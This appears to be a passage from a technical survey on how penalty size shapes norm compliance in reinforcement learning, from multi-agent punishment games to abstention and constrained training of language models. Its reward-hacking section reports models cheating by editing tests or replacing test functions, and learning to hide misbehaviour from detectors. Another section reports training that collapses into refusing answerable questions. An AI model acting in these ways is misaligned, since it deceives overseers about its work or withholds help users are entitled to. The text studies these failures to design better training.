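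In other groups, eating the poisonous berry broke a taboo and changed the offender's colour as the other agents saw it. Another agent could then hit the offender with a beam. The offender lost 35 points and the punisher gained a net 15. These groups did learn to avoid the poison. The punishment could arrive much sooner than the poison's effects, so the agents could more easily connect it with eating the berry.

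Ignoring delay and poisoning, a penalty of 35 makes a 4-point berry worth skipping if the chance of punishment is above about 11%. Early in training, the agents lacked the skill to punish offenders reliably. They first learnt to stop hitting innocent agents, then got better at hitting offenders, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berry.

Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. The groups became better at avoiding the poison, even though the penalty was still 35. In the later stages of training, they also ate fewer forbidden berries in total than groups with one taboo, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. Some of the groups with one taboo went back to punishing innocent agents, but none of the groups with two did.

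The likely reason is that the extra violations early on with two taboos gave the agents more opportunities to learn how to punish and what happens to offenders. The additional taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, perhaps because enforcing a pointless rule itself reduces reward.

In this experiment, the environment showed the agents who had broken a rule. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents inferred the rules from who got punished. Each agent learned from a public record of all punishments to predict what the group disapproved of. It earned a small bonus for punishing in line with its prediction and lost points for punishing against it.

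They tested these agents in two games. In one, berries grow faster if the agents agree on a single colour to plant. In the other, the agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. In both games, an agent can benefit from the others' work without doing any itself.

Groups of these agents coordinated better than groups of ordinary learning agents and earned more, even counting their losses from punishment. The penalty was the same size for both kinds of agent. The number of punishments stayed about the same in the planting game and rose in the cleaning game, so Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the improvement must have come from how the agents used punishment.

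Poorly targeted punishment has the same effect as the courier's unreliable camera. If other agents punish the courier equally often on both routes, no penalty, however large, makes the legal route more attractive.

A public record of punishments helped the agents punish consistently. When each agent learnt only from the punishments it saw itself, groups still earned more than groups of ordinary agents, but less than groups with the public record. Consistent punishment can also support a bad norm. Some groups settled on planting blue berries, which none of the agents preferred.

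### What punishment costs the group

Penalties among interacting agents can use up part of what the norm is meant to protect, unlike a penalty that is only a number in a training program. In the game of Köster and colleagues, each correct punishment reduces the group's total by 20 points, because the offender loses 35 and the punisher gains 15. A mistaken punishment reduces it by 55, because the punished agent still loses 35 and the punisher loses 20 and receives nothing back.

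Excluding an offender also deprives the group of that offender's contribution. Mahmoud and colleagues give the example of a file-sharing network that blocks members who download files without sharing any. If a ten-minute block is enough to change a member's behaviour, the network loses 20 minutes of that member's participation for no benefit when it imposes a 30-minute block. Other members may need more than 30 minutes. Mahmoud and colleagues' simulation only subtracts points, so it does not measure lost participation.

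In the games of Vinitsky and colleagues, an agent that is hit twice in quick succession loses 10 points and disappears for 25 steps. The group loses little work if the agent was idle, but more if it was planting or cleaning. A longer removal might deter more violations, but it would also increase the loss from every mistake.

Enforcers may also respond to a larger penalty by checking less often. Suppose an inspector wants to keep the courier off the shortcut with as few checks as possible. With a penalty of 40, the inspector has to check just over 10% of trips, and with a penalty of 80, just over 5%. Doubling the penalty then reduces the inspector's work but leaves the shortcut as attractive as before.

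*Understanding the Interaction between Cyclists' Traffic Violations and Enforcement Strategies* reports a similar effect in a model where cyclists and enforcers keep adapting to each other. As the fine increased through three levels, the probability of enforcement fluctuated around 83%, 63% and 50%, and the probability of a violation around 38%, 30% and 25%. The larger fines reduced violations, but presumably by less than if enforcement had stayed at 83%.

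## What does penalty size do in the training of language models?

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the model's action is usually a whole answer, which a program or another model then scores. Much of the recent research on penalty size concerns the norm that a model should not assert what it does not know. A designer can't eliminate violations just by raising the penalty for wrong answers, because a model can avoid every wrong answer only by never answering.

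### A penalty that sets a standard

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess partly because tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

They propose that a right answer should earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0 points, and a wrong answer a penalty p. If the model has a probability k of being right, answering is worth

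k − (1 − k)p

This is positive when k is greater than p/(1 + p), so to make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a target t, the designer sets p to t/(1 − t).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | any |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the bar at 67%.)

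Knox and colleagues used the same calculation to find how much crash risk a driving reward allows. Each penalty size sets a different standard, so there is no single threshold the designer has to clear to get compliance. The right standard depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

A designer can also set the confidence threshold by rewarding abstention. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% confident. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different abstention rewards and found that adjusting them directly controlled the balance between accuracy and false answers.

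Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the question, but models may ignore it. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the stated penalty made almost no difference. At a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong 10% of the time would score far higher by abstaining on every question.

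### Training at different penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into training. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and logic puzzles in which the solver works out which of five to seven people are lying. They trained a separate copy of the model at each of six penalty sizes.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. These models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they had learnt to judge which puzzles they could solve. At a penalty of 10, fewer than 1% of answers were wrong, and at 20 the model abstained on every puzzle.

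Even at a penalty of 20, a better policy existed than abstaining on everything. When the experimenters took the model trained at a penalty of 10 and scored it with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while a model that never answers scores zero. The larger penalty had stopped training from finding a policy that the same small model could learn. Training at 10 nearly failed in the same way. After about 80 steps, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%.

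The penalty for badly formatted or overlong answers may have contributed. It was half the penalty for a wrong answer, so at the highest setting, a model that ran out of space while working on a hard puzzle lost 10 points.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed a more gradual trade-off on competition mathematics. The table includes the score each model would get per 100 questions at two penalties, calculated from the published rates.

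| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 88% | 6.3% | 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduced wrong answers by 3.5 per 100 questions, but it also reduced right answers by about 25. This trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, but not if the harm and the good are equal.

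Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with varying penalties and stated the current penalty in each question. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

### Why a model may stop answering

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a penalty can make a model refuse questions it can answer. The same parameters control whether the model answers each question, so learning to refuse hard questions can make it refuse easy ones too.

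Suppose a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time, and half the questions are of each kind. The optimal policy at a penalty of 1 or 3 is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones. But the average value of answering everything depends on the penalty:

| Penalty | Easy question | Hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.90 | −0.60 | +0.15 |
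| 3 | +0.80 | −2.20 | −0.70 |

At a penalty of 3, a model that can't yet tell the questions apart does best by answering all of them less often. Once it hardly ever answers, it receives few of the rewards that would teach it to answer the easy questions again. In this example, the risk begins at a penalty of about 1.35, where the model's overall accuracy of 57.5% no longer reaches the required confidence.

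Developers usually also penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that, in their setting, this safeguard loses its effect at the same point as the reward does, because both depend on how often the model still answers. The average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so the collapse looks like improvement on a training chart.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points. For questions the model could still answer correctly about 95% of the time, the median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When the experimenters removed the rewards for the hard questions and changed nothing else, the probability stayed near 100%. The probability also collapsed in a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, but that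 model began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

Penalising needless abstention can counteract this. *Abstain-R1* (2026) compared penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 for abstaining on an answerable question. Without a penalty, the model refused far more of these questions and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 gave higher accuracy and fewer false refusals than 0.5, and the model still handled unanswerable questions well.

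Another option is to take abstention out of training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence level, and rewarded them for being right and for reporting their confidence accurately. Users can then discard answers below whatever confidence level they choose. Che and colleagues recommend a similar method, provided that being right counts for more than reporting confidence accurately. Otherwise, a model can earn more reward by giving worse answers to hard questions and accurately reporting low confidence in them.

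### How group normalisation cancels the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues used a training method that preserves the size of the penalty. The standard version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular way to train language models, often does not. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
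3. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.
4. It makes answers with a positive result, called the advantage, more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Seven earn 1 point, and the eighth violates a norm and earns 1 − p. The average is 1 − p/8, so the violator is 7p/8 below average and the others are p/8 above it. The standard deviation is about 0.33p. After the division, p cancels:

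Violating answer: −0.875p / 0.33p ≈ −2.65
Other answers: 0.125p / 0.33p ≈ +0.38

Penalties of 0.01 and 1,000 therefore have the same effect on this group. (Many programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which matters only for extremely small penalties.) If all eight answers violate the norm, they receive the same reward and an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the group however large the penalty is. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which answer scored higher.

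The size of the penalty matters again when a group contains a third reward value. For example, a group might have four right answers that earn 1 point each, three "I don't know" answers that earn 0, and one wrong answer that loses p points.

| Penalty | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of "I don't know" | Advantage of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
| 3 | +0.69 | −0.10 | −2.46 |
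| 9 | +0.51 | +0.20 | −2.62 |
| 100 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 |

A larger penalty makes abstaining more attractive, as intended. But at a penalty of 100, training encourages abstaining almost as much as answering correctly, because the penalty is so far from the other rewards that the division leaves those rewards close together.

Such groups are uncommon, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted one model to follow whatever confidence target the user states, using the penalties proposed by Kalai and colleagues. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed because the model behaved the same way for every target. He and colleagues repeated that attempt and found that most groups contained only one or two reward values, so most of the information about the target never reached the model.

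They then left out the division by the standard deviation. When the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the new model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, a clear response to the target but still short of 90%. Putting the division back made the abstention rates for different targets nearly identical again.

Without the division, however, large penalties can destabilise training. At a target of 90% a wrong answer loses 9 points, and at 99% it would lose 99. He and colleagues multiplied all the rewards for a target t by 1 − t. At 90%, a right answer then earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9, which leaves the required confidence unchanged. The model failed to distinguish the targets when the rewards were scaled this way throughout training, and its abstention rate fluctuated sharply when they were not scaled at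 all. Training worked best when it started with the full penalties and gradually scaled them down. All these versions have the same optimal policy, so the differences come entirely from how the model learned.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem when a model rarely answers. Suppose seven of eight responses are "I don't know" and one is an answer. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues show that training then encourages any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right, as if the penalty were 1. A designer who sets the penalty at 4.5 so that the model answers only when it is at least 82% confident gets a 50% threshold on these questions instead.

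This may help explain why *TruthRL* (2025) reported good results with standard GRPO. Its intended penalty was already 1, so replacing that penalty with 1 changed nothing. Abstention increased in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and decreased in groups that also contained a right answer. *KARL* (2026) found the same rewards less reliable, because groups without a right answer dominated what the model learnt about abstaining. In these groups, "I don't know" has a positive advantage whenever it earns more than a wrong answer, and reducing the penalty from 1 to 0.1 would not make that advantage smaller.

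Division can also turn a minor penalty into a major one. If all eight answers fail the task and one loses 0.1 points for bad formatting, that answer's advantage is again −2.65. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this effect for a small bonus given to language-model agents partway through a task. The bonus hardly changed the total reward but could dominate training when every attempt in a group failed.

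One reason to keep the division is that it automatically adjusts the step size, as *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the division made little difference when rewards were rare and free of noise, but that results were better without it when rewards were frequent and noisy. *Plan-R1* (2025), on planning routes for vehicles, warns that the division can distort training when the sizes of the rewards reflect priorities. Penalties scaled to the seriousness of a violation are an example. Like reward clipping, the division can discard the differences in size that the designer intended.

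### Penalties for detected reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model that writes code might alter the tests used to check that code. A designer can penalise this behaviour if a detector flags it.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could cheat by editing the problem or its tests, and a detector identified these edits without error by comparing the files before and after. An honest solution earned 1 point, a failed attempt 0, and a cheat 1 − p, where the penalty p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

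The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was first trained on examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. Without a penalty, it came to cheat on over 96% of problems. All three penalties brought this below 20%, and larger ones worked better. The model's honest performance also recovered and kept improving. The benefit carried over to other programming problems, where the share of apparently successful solutions that cheated fell as the penalty rose, from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on another.

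None of these penalties makes cheating worse than failing. If the model has a probability k of solving a problem honestly, an honest attempt earns k on average and a cheat earns 1 − p, where p is the penalty. An optimal policy therefore cheats whenever k is below 1 − p, or below 75% at the smallest penalty and 25% at the largest. This would explain why larger penalties worked better and why some cheating could remain. Removing the cheating examples before training worked better than any of the penalties. Cheating then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems.

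Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied less reliable detectors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. The model they trained, Qwen3-4B, earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests, and it could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. The penalty for a detected cheat was half, equal to or twice the 3 points for passing, which left the model with 2, 0.5 or −2.5 points.

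The smallest penalty did not stop the cheating at all. Even a detected cheat earned more than an honest attempt, which was worth about 1.55 points at the model's success rate of 35%. Larger penalties suppressed cheating better. But when the penalty was largest and the deduction grew with the detector's suspicion, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time and made their mistakes at random. With the 90% detector and a penalty of 3, they calculate that cheating is worth 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25, since the detector wrongly flags some honest work. The same arithmetic gives the penalty needed at other accuracies:

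| Accuracy of the detector | Penalty needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 |
| 90% | 2.44 |
| 70% | 4.88 |
| 50% | no penalty is enough |

A larger penalty can therefore make up for a mediocre detector but not for a useless one, as with the courier's unreliable camera. No experiment seems to have combined several penalty sizes with detectors of several known accuracies, so the figures in this table are untested.

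The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors that were at least as accurate before training. A model can't learn to exploit the simulated detectors' mistakes because they are random, whereas penalising the visible signs of misbehaviour can teach it to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Better detectors and easier problems both reduced cheating. Without any detector, the model learnt to cheat in every run on the hardest problems but in only 60% of runs on the easiest.

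Detector quality also made a large difference in *hacktrace* (2026), which multiplied a detector's suspicion score by 10 and subtracted the result from the reward. With a simple detector that looked only at the text of the final files, the share of passing solutions that were cheats rose from 5.6% early in training to 46% later. With a detector trained on the model's behaviour, the share fell from 2.2% to 1.5%. Honest solutions were penalised too, losing an average of 3.4 points with the first detector and 1.4 with the second. A larger multiplier would have increased these losses in proportion.

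For most other norms, nobody seems to have published a comparable study of penalty size in language models. *TherapyGym*, which compares four sizes of safety penalty, is an exception. There appears to be no such study of norms that conflict, or of obligations that arise only after a model breaks another norm. The experiments on honesty and cheating used fairly small models, so it is uncertain whether the same penalties would have similar effects on the much larger models that leading companies release.

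## Can the penalty be set automatically instead of by hand?

A training program can adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the agent's norm violations exceed a limit and lowering it when they fall below that limit. The designer then chooses how many violations to allow instead of how many points to deduct for each one. This method doesn't need a model of the environment, as convex-hull sizing does, and it can reach its target in a single training run, which a search over trial penalties can't.

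### A limit on violations

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. (A Markov decision process is the mathematical name for an environment with states, actions and rewards, like those described so far.) With G(π) for the expected task return of a policy π and D(π) for its expected number of violations, the problem is to

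maximise G(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. To turn this into a problem that ordinary algorithms can solve, we combine both parts into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, p) = G(π) − p × (D(π) − d)

Here p can't be negative. Researchers usually write it as λ and call it the Lagrange multiplier, but it works the same way as the penalty p in earlier sections. If p is fixed, p × d is a constant, so finding the policy that maximises L is the same as finding the one that maximises task reward minus p points per violation.

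Suppose that for every policy, an opponent picks the p that makes L as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising p. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent minimizes L by setting p to zero, which leaves G(π). So the policy that does best against this opponent is the one with the highest task return among those within the limit.

In practice, the program improves the policy and adjusts p in turn. When p increases by 1, L falls by D(π) − d, so an opponent trying to lower L should move p in proportion to that difference:

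new p = old p + η × (D(π) − d), or zero if that is negative

The step size η controls how quickly the penalty reacts. Spoor and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that, in principle, choosing the penalty first and then the policy gives the same optimum as solving the original problem.

### The courier with an allowance

Suppose the courier may use the forbidden shortcut on at most a quarter of its trips, so the limit d is 0.25 violations per trip. It earns the most by taking the shortcut on exactly 25% of trips and the legal route on the rest, for an average of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 points per trip.

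As with the earlier 10% allowance, no fixed penalty reliably produces this behaviour, because the courier switches from always taking the shortcut to never taking it when p rises above 4.

The table shows what happens under the update rule if p starts at zero, η is 0.6, and the courier switches to its best policy after every update.

| Round | Penalty | Route on every trip | Change in the penalty |
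|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0 to 3.60 | shortcut | +0.45 per round |
| 10 | 4.05 | legal | −0.15 |
| 11 | 3.90 | shortcut | +0.45 |
| 12 | 4.35 | legal | −0.15 |
| 13 | 4.20 | legal | −0.15 |
| 14 | 4.05 | legal | −0.15 |

Rounds 11 to 14 then repeat forever. The courier takes the shortcut in one round out of four, so it meets the limit exactly and averages 7 points per trip. With smaller steps, the penalty would settle closer to 4. But each policy along the way either always breaks the norm or never does. If training stops at an arbitrary moment, the finished courier has a one in four chance of taking the shortcut on every trip. The designer can avoid this by saving the last four policies and picking one at random for each trip. An algorithm that changes the policy gradually may also settle on a policy that takes the shortcut only some of the time.

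The penalty settles at the number of points that one more permitted violation would add to the courier's best average. For any limit d between 0 and 1, that average is 6 + 4d points, so the penalty settles at 4. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a "learned price of constraint violation". If the limit is 1 or more, the courier can take the shortcut every time, and the penalty drops to zero.

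For an outright prohibition, the designer sets d to zero, so the rule can never lower the penalty. In the example, p climbs to 4.2 in seven rounds and stays there, just above the compliance threshold, and nobody has to calculate what the shortcut was worth. However, this fails if compliance is never perfect. If the legal route carries the same 1% risk of an accidental violation as before, the penalty keeps growing by 0.006 per round. After about 100,000 rounds it passes 600, and the courier stays at the depot for good. To keep the courier delivering, the designer has to set the limit d no lower than the accident rate.

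Several norms can each have their own limit and penalty, but the agent must be able to meet all the limits at once. The courier with the urgent medicine must either cross a pedestrian street or miss its deadline. If both limits are zero, both penalties grow forever, and the courier alternates between the two violations, even though the deadline ranks higher. The designer has to build the ranking into the limits, for instance by permitting one street crossing per trip. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, note that a penalty that never stops growing is a useful warning that the agent may be unable to meet its limit.

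### How the update rule reached deep reinforcement learning

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained neural networks this way. They proved that training converges to a policy within the limit under certain conditions, including that the penalty changes much more slowly than the policy and that training cannot get stuck at a policy that exceeds the limit.

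They tested the method on six simulated robots that had to move without straining their motors. The limit was an average torque of 25%. Three of the robots show the range of results, with torque followed by task reward:

| Penalty | Swimmer | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4% / 94 | 37.8% / 2,990 | 24.6% / 3,364 |
| 0.00001 | 37.4% / 65 | 40.8% / 2,462 | 28.4% / 3,199 |
| 0.1 | 32.8% / 17 | 13.9% / 0 | 13.6% / 824 |
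| 100 | 2.4% / 12 | 13.9% / −2 | 17.8% / 266 |
| Adjusted automatically | 24.0% / 73 | 26.7% / 1,547 | 25.2% / 592 |

A fixed penalty of 0.1 was too small for the swimmer but so large for the half-cheetah that the robot earned no reward. The automatic penalty brought all three robots close to the limit, though two ended slightly above it. The walker met the limit and earned 3,364 points without any penalty, so the automatic method lost most of that reward with no benefit. The fixed penalties were far apart, and a value between 0.00001 and 0.1 might have done well on some of the robots.

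A slow penalty allows many violations before it takes full effect, and the penalty then tends to overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained the overshoot by treating training as a control problem, in which the penalty is the control and the limit is the target. The rule adds up all past violations above the limit, so the penalty keeps rising as long as there are too many, and is still high when the agent has already corrected its behaviour. Engineers call this integral control. Stooke and colleagues added the two other terms of a standard industrial controller:

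p = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (accumulated excess) + K_D × (latest increase in violations)

As before, p can't go below zero. The first term responds immediately to the current number of violations and shrinks as soon as they decline. The last term raises the penalty when violations are increasing, even if they are still below the limit.

In tests with simulated robots, including a four-legged one, the original rule led to oscillation or overshoot in most environments. The first term removed most of this and kept the task reward high. Making the original rule faster also reduced the oscillation, but the penalty then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

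The simple rule takes longer to reach the right penalty when the task rewards are larger. If the courier earned 100 and 60 points instead of 10 and 6, the penalty would have to reach 40, which would take 89 rounds of constant violations instead of nine. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues also rescaled the penalty's effect on each update to match that of the task reward. Training then went almost identically when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

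### Charging only for the excess

There is also a way to meet a limit with a fixed penalty, if the agent pays only for violations above the limit. This is called an exact penalty method. The agent maximises

G(π) − κ × max(0, D(π) − d)

where κ is a fixed coefficient. Suppose the courier takes the shortcut on a share x of its trips. Up to a share of 25%, each extra shortcut earns 4 points and incurs no penalty. Beyond that, it earns 4 and loses κ. With κ at 5, 50 or 5,000, the best share is exactly 25%.

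Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this works in general once κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier, which is 4 for the courier. Strictly, κ has to be larger than the multiplier, because at exactly 4 every share from 25% to 100% gives the same total of 7 points. When d is zero, the excess is the number of violations and the method becomes the fixed penalty of earlier sections, so the compliance threshold is a special case of this result.

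The shape of the penalty affects whether a finite coefficient can enforce the limit exactly. If the courier lost κ times the square of the excess, the best share would be 0.25 + 2/κ, which is 45% for a κ of 10 and 27% for a κ of 100, but never exactly 25%. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties in general typically need an infinitely large coefficient to match the original problem. For a finite coefficient to be enough, the penalty must have a kink at the limit, as in the formula of Zhang and colleagues, and some further conditions must hold.

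A very large κ can harm training, even though it does not harm the optimal policy. The excess is a property of the whole policy, so the algorithm has to estimate it from a sample of trips. If the sample is just under the limit, the algorithm applies no penalty, and if it is just over, the algorithm penalizes each violation by κ. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from estimating a new policy's results with data from the old one grows in proportion to κ. In their tests, a fairly wide range of coefficients worked well, and one fixed κ gave good results across tasks if they first rescaled the estimates for reward and violations to a standard size.

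In *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024) combined the two ideas by training a network to adjust the penalty to the degree of violation.

### Comparisons of fixed and adaptive penalties

Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed and automatic penalties on a simple classification task that required the model to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for adjusting the penalty automatically. Fifteen of them reached the target, and the other five were too small to reach it in time. With the automatic penalty, the model was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty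 that came closest to the target.

A finer search would probably have found a suitable fixed penalty between 1 and 2.15, as the paper acknowledges. More importantly, the step size for automatic adjustment needs much less precision than a fixed penalty. In another of the paper's examples, finding the right fixed penalty took seven training runs, while adjusting it automatically made a run only about 2% to 5% longer.

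Ramirez and colleagues also give an example where no fixed penalty works. The task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. With a coefficient below 1, the solution exceeds the limit, and with a coefficient above 1, sin x falls all the way to zero. The courier example is similar, except that the courier can mix its two routes, while here the solution must be a single value of x between the two extremes. The simple update rule also fails on this problem. They had to add a term like the first one in Stooke and colleagues' controller, after which the method found the right answer at every limit they tried.

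None of this is reinforcement learning, where the evidence is more mixed. Spoor and colleagues compared automatic penalties with the best fixed weights from their sweep on four navigation tasks. The simple update rule matched the best fixed weight on two tasks and beat it on the other two. They attribute the improvement to differences in how training proceeds. An agent whose penalty starts at zero can learn the task before the penalty becomes large, like the courier whose designer raises the penalty as the courier gets more skilled. The fixed weights may also have done worse partly because they missed the limit, as in the task where agents averaged 4.75 instead of 25.

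Stooke and colleagues' controller did less well in these tests than in the original ones. It reduced oscillation only when carefully tuned, and it was not consistently better than the simple rule. It also requires three numbers to be set, rather than the simple rule's one. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It reports better results in simulation, but nobody has yet shown that the controller works on real robots.

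How an automatic penalty adapts can greatly affect how often the agent violates a limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two automatic methods on a simulated four-legged robot. One always starts penalising at half the permitted level, and the other adjusts that threshold based on recent violations. The second method cut the violation rate from 24.8% to 6.7% and earned slightly more reward.

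An adaptive penalty can also do worse than a fixed one when the program can't measure violations accurately. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) studies the search for good designs, not reinforcement learning. In its tests, a fixed multiplier did as well as an adaptive one on one problem and clearly better on another, probably because the adaptive multiplier responded to noise in the early estimates. Each method had only four runs.

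*LACONIC* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of fixed and automatic penalties for language models. It penalised length to try to keep answers to maths problems within 1,000 tokens (pieces of words). Among the fixed penalties tried (0.001, 0.01 and 0.05), small ones hardly shortened the answers, and large ones made them short but clearly less accurate. An automatic penalty gave better accuracy with much shorter answers. This is a favourable case, though, because excess length is easier to measure than most violations.

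Developers training chatbots to be harmless have used both adaptive and fixed penalties. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while a model's answers were more harmful than the limit allowed, then fell once they were within it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces an earlier method's adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that has a kink, like that of Zhang and colleagues.

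An agent that meets a limit in training may not meet it later. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), language models stayed within all their limits on the training problems, but their results shifted slightly on new ones. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty has the same weakness.

### Who chooses the limit?

The designer still has to choose a number, but Ramirez and colleagues argue that a limit is a better number to choose than a penalty because it is in the same units as what people care about. "At most one violation in a hundred trips" means the same in every town, while a penalty of 40 points can't be interpreted without knowing what the courier earns. Other people can also check whether the agent meets its limit. Raising a limit openly relaxes a requirement, whereas lowering a penalty may look like a technical adjustment.

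This answer is convincing when violations are easy to count, but weaker when another model scores them. Loosening the limit for the chatbot trained with the primal-dual method made its replies more helpful but less harmless, and the researchers chose a limit of 1.495 because it balanced the two well. That number comes from a scoring model and has no obvious meaning to an outsider, so choosing it is much like choosing a penalty.

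A limit also permits violations up to that limit, however little the agent gains from them. Suppose the shortcut earns the courier only 6.01 points instead of 10. With d at 0.25, the courier still takes the shortcut on a quarter of its trips, gaining 0.01 points each time, and the penalty settles at 0.01. A fixed penalty of 4 would have prevented all these violations. If the shortcut were instead worth a million points because it saved a life, a courier that had reached its limit would still have to refuse. When each violation does roughly the same harm, a fixed penalty based on that harm handles both cases better. Ramirez and colleagues accept part of this, and recommend penalties for preferences and limits for non-negotiable requirements.

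An automatic penalty can also fail when violations go undetected. If a camera catches only one shortcut in ten, a courier that takes the shortcut on every trip appears to break the norm on 10% of trips. This is below the limit of 25%, so the program never raises the penalty above zero. To correct for this, the designer has to lower the limit to 2.5% detected violations, after which the penalty settles at 40. A designer who sets the penalty by hand can instead raise p to just over 40. Both corrections require knowing what fraction of violations the camera catches.

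### Violations on the way to the limit

The courier took only shortcuts for nine rounds before its penalty was large enough. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), on legged robots, identifies this delay as a possible cause of violations during learning. In a simulator, such violations harm nobody, and Spoor and colleagues suggest that selecting a good policy at the end may matter more than avoiding violations throughout. But a robot that learns in a real street can harm people while its penalty is still too small.

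A designer can start with a higher penalty. If p starts at 5, the courier never takes the shortcut in the early rounds. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of test environments, comes with the advice that a higher starting value makes exploration safer but may keep the agent from completing its task. The designer is then back to choosing the penalty partly by hand, although the program can correct a poor guess.

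### Averages that hide the worst cases

A limit on the average violation score allows a few very bad episodes if the others are good enough. *Saute RL* (2022) reports results for a simulated car that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. An agent with an automatic penalty averaged a violation score of 16.65 per episode, but the score was 51 or more in one episode in ten and above 64 in one in a hundred. These results come from training, so they include early mistakes.

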